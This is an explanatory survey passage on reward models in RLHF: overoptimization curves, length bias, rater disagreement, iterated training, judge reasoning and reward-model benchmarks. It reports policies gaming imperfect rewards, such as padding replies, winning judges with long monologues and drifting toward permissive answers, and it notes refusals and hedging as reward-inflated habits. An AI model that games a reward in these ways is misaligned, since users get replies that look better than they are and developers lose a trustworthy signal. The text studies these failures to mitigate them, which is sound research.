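Razin and colleagues also measured how much a reward model's accuracy depends on the source of its training replies. They trained reward models on a public dataset of replies from many models, on replies from the policy itself, or on a mixture. The table shows the percentage of pairs each reward model ranked correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

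| Training prompts with the policy's own replies | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

Testing the first reward model only on the dataset would greatly overestimate its accuracy on the policy's replies. Part of the gap may arise because two replies from the same policy are close in quality and therefore harder to rank. But training on the policy's replies raised accuracy on them by 7.3 points, so the difference between those replies and the original training data also matters. These figures are for the policy before reinforcement learning, which would make its replies differ even more from that data.

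### Measuring overoptimization

Having people judge a policy at every stage of training, for many reward models, is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, marking the higher-scoring reply in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

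They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, or proxy, and recorded the gold score. One method was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ replies and the proxy chooses one. Best-of-$n$ leaves the policy's parameters unchanged, but it still changes the distribution of replies. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is

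$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the following curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and the proxy. The gold score is zero for the original policy, and its unit is one standard deviation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

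The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero. This happens at $d = a/2b$, where the gold score is $a^2/4b$. The paper shows its fitted values only in charts, but if, for example, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats.

| Number of candidates, $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
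| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, 16 candidates give about 79% of the largest possible gain, and increasing the number from 1,400 to 60,000 makes the replies worse. With a less robust proxy, the gold score would peak much sooner. If $b$ were 0.4, it would peak at about 12 candidates and reach only 0.63. For reinforcement learning, the same calculation gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$.

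One of the paper's questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 replies according to a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 candidates, the top-ranked reply was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, so single questions do not follow the smooth average curve.

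### Why the gold score falls

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise have normal distributions with mean zero and the same variance. A reply with a proxy score of 2 then has an expected gold score of 1, and one with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. The expected gold score rises only half as much as the proxy score, but a higher proxy score still means a better reply on average.

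The gold score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse as the replies become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so for answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They think errors of this kind are mostly responsible for the $b$ term.

Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so they withstood more optimization. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a better gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost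 the same KL divergence.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from it. Its effect was like ending training early. This can still be useful, since developers usually cannot see the true score and so do not know when to stop. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

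Their experiment also leaves out labeler error, because the gold model defines what is good and its labels are therefore correct by construction. Real labelers can prefer a reply that only appears to meet their needs, and optimizing against a perfect model of their choices would still encourage such replies.

### Later tests of the curves

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar rise and fall without a separate reward model. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, and GPT-4 judged the results. When the policies could move far from the reference model, they did best after about a quarter of the first pass through the data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well. Policy size mattered more than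 in the earlier experiment, with 1-billion-parameter policies overoptimizing much sooner than 6.9-billion-parameter ones. This makes sense because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as consistent across RLHF, DPO and methods that select among finished replies.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

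$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit. Collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, doubling what 1,000 comparisons achieve would take a trillion.

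To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score and $\log M$ for 99.0%, so the smallest proxy's results do not distinguish the two formulas. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better. Growth in proportion to $M$ fitted the smallest proxy's results far worse, at 57.1%. More comparisons therefore improve the gold score, but the gains shrink quickly. The researchers selected or reweighted existing replies and did not train policies, so the formula still needs testing with full reinforcement learning and human labels.

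### Length and other biases

A small bias in the reward model can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 for every word, because informative replies in its training data tended to be longer. Padding a reply with fifty useless words then raises its reward by 0.5. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio of the padded reply's probability to the short reply's is $e^5$, or about 148, times higher under the best policy than under the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model for summaries was also biased toward length.

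Correcting for length during training solves only part of the problem. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, a length correction changed the results at each KL divergence, but the win rate still rose and then fell as the divergence increased. They also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker policies, which suggests that models with limited capacity rely more on simple features.

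Other biases are harder to measure than length. Lambert and Calandra list self-doubt, hedging, repeated phrases and refusals among ChatGPT's habits and attribute them to phrases that earn more reward than their value to the user justifies. In an example from Lai and colleagues, a user says a presentation went terribly. One reply sympathizes and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other offers a clinical explanation of anxiety. A judge correctly chose the sympathetic reply but gave the bulleted list as its reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could earn reward by adding bullet points to an unkind reply.

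### Raters who disagree

Lambert and Calandra report that reward models usually reach an accuracy of at most 60% to 75% on unseen human comparisons. Some of this error may be unavoidable because people disagree. If 70% of people prefer the same reply in each pair, a reward model that always picks the majority's choice agrees with a random rater only 70% of the time. Two random raters agree in only $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of cases.

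It matters whether raters disagree by mistake or because they want different things. Mistakes tend to cancel out with more data. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, the gold score still grew with the number of comparisons, much as it did without the noise. But their noise varied around a single true score that all raters would share if they judged perfectly, so it does not represent raters who want different things.

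Real differences in taste do not cancel out. Suppose 60% of users want a brief answer about Ben Nevis and 40% want a detailed one. With a weak KL penalty, RLHF would give nearly everyone the brief answer, just as it would come to favor one of two synonyms. Collecting more comparisons would make the 60% estimate more precise, but it would not help the users who want detail.

A reward model that takes the user into account could serve both groups. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models recognize individual users' preferences, and its scores correlated better with the quality of the resulting policies than those of other benchmarks did. A personalized reward model needs information about each user, but for a new user it may have only the current conversation.

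### Several qualities in one score

A single score also doesn't show why a reply did well. Suppose one reply to the climber scores 0.9 for engagingness and 0.5 for groundedness, while another scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, they average 0.70 and 0.65, so training favors the less grounded reply. A developer who sees only the averages cannot tell that the policy is becoming more engaging but less grounded.

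With separate scores, the developer could instead require a groundedness of at least 0.8 and choose the most engaging reply that passes, much as LaMDA first filtered its candidates for safety. But separate scores do not remove the conflict. Meta's researchers still had to decide how much helpfulness to give up for more hearts.

In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) try to break a finished reward down into separate qualities. Their method compares replies from successive stages of training. A language model proposes a quality, in plain words, that could explain the changes in reward, and the method then looks for another to explain what remains. The weighted lists of qualities captured more than 90% of the reward behavior of popular open reward models. In a case study on safety, they found that a reward model also encouraged the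 policy to discuss illegal acts more permissively. A developer could use such a list to find a bad incentive before release, but they did not test whether training on the separate qualities gives better replies.

### Fresh comparisons and ensembles

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar replies is to collect comparisons of the current policy's replies and retrain the reward model. If $k$ rounds of training cover the same total distance $d$ and the fitted values of $a$ and $b$ stay the same, Gao and colleagues' curve implies an extra gold score of $b\,d\log k$. The gain shrinks with each new round, from $0.69\,bd$ for the second to $0.41\,bd$ for the third and $0.29\,bd$ for the fourth.

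Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, most of the reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled replies to 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive, although some overoptimization remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

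Training the reward model on all comparisons so far worked best. Using only the latest ones also prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons help even when the reward model trains on no more data than in the first round. Restarting the policy from the supervised model in each round was also important, because policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover from earlier overoptimization.

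Another remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. Averaging can cancel errors that the models do not share, but it cannot remove a shared bias toward length. Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and found no significant gain over using the latest one alone. With 160-million-parameter reward models, ensembles did much better and, by the fourth round, nearly matched training on all the data. As a substitute for pooling the comparisons, ensembles take a lot of compute because several reward models must run during training.

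### Written criteria and reasons

When a judge writes out its reasons, developers can check whether it chose a reply for the right ones. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, write reference reasons for comparisons in existing benchmarks and then decide whether each judge's reasons matched them. The table shows results on HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences. The last column gives the percentage of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match the reference reasons.

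| Judge | Correct verdicts | Wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B, whose policy collapsed | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, whose policy improved | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-14B after training on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-14B after training on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge slightly more accurate but more often right for the wrong reasons. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right improved both measures, and policies trained with such judges did better in science, coding, instruction following and general tasks. One weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and decided whether the judge's reasons matched them, although the researchers checked its decisions against human annotators. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict.

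A policy can still exploit a reward based on written criteria if the criteria leave something out. Gandhi and colleagues used a judge with two clear criteria for simulated dialogue, and the policy satisfied them with long monologues. In their work on factual accuracy, Chen, Asai and colleagues had more success with a rule against contradictions, probably because the rule was narrow and the judge could check replies against web pages.

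### Better benchmarks for reward models

Developers could avoid some failures if they could identify a good reward model before training a policy with it, but the early evidence was discouraging. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark, correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

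*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good reply among four. Another part tests whether it gives similar scores to equally good answers, such as "red" and "green" when a user asks for a color of the rainbow. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 replies.

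The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of PPO. When Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Some high-scoring reward models produced poor policies because their developers had built them from a different model than the policy or trained them on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a top reward model to their own model.

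Razin and colleagues help explain why reward models work differently in best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. Best-of-$n$ sampling depends only on how the replies are ranked, and they prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores of the policy's likely replies are, which varies between policies. In their experiments with public reward models, the best one depended on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy.

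Specialized benchmarks may be more informative, but they need a sound measure of the final replies. *PRMB* (2026) evaluates reward models for long counseling conversations. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.70 with their results in best-of-$n$ sampling, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. However, the researchers scored the chosen replies by their similarity to a counselor's actual words, so a better reply that differed from the counselor's could lower the score.
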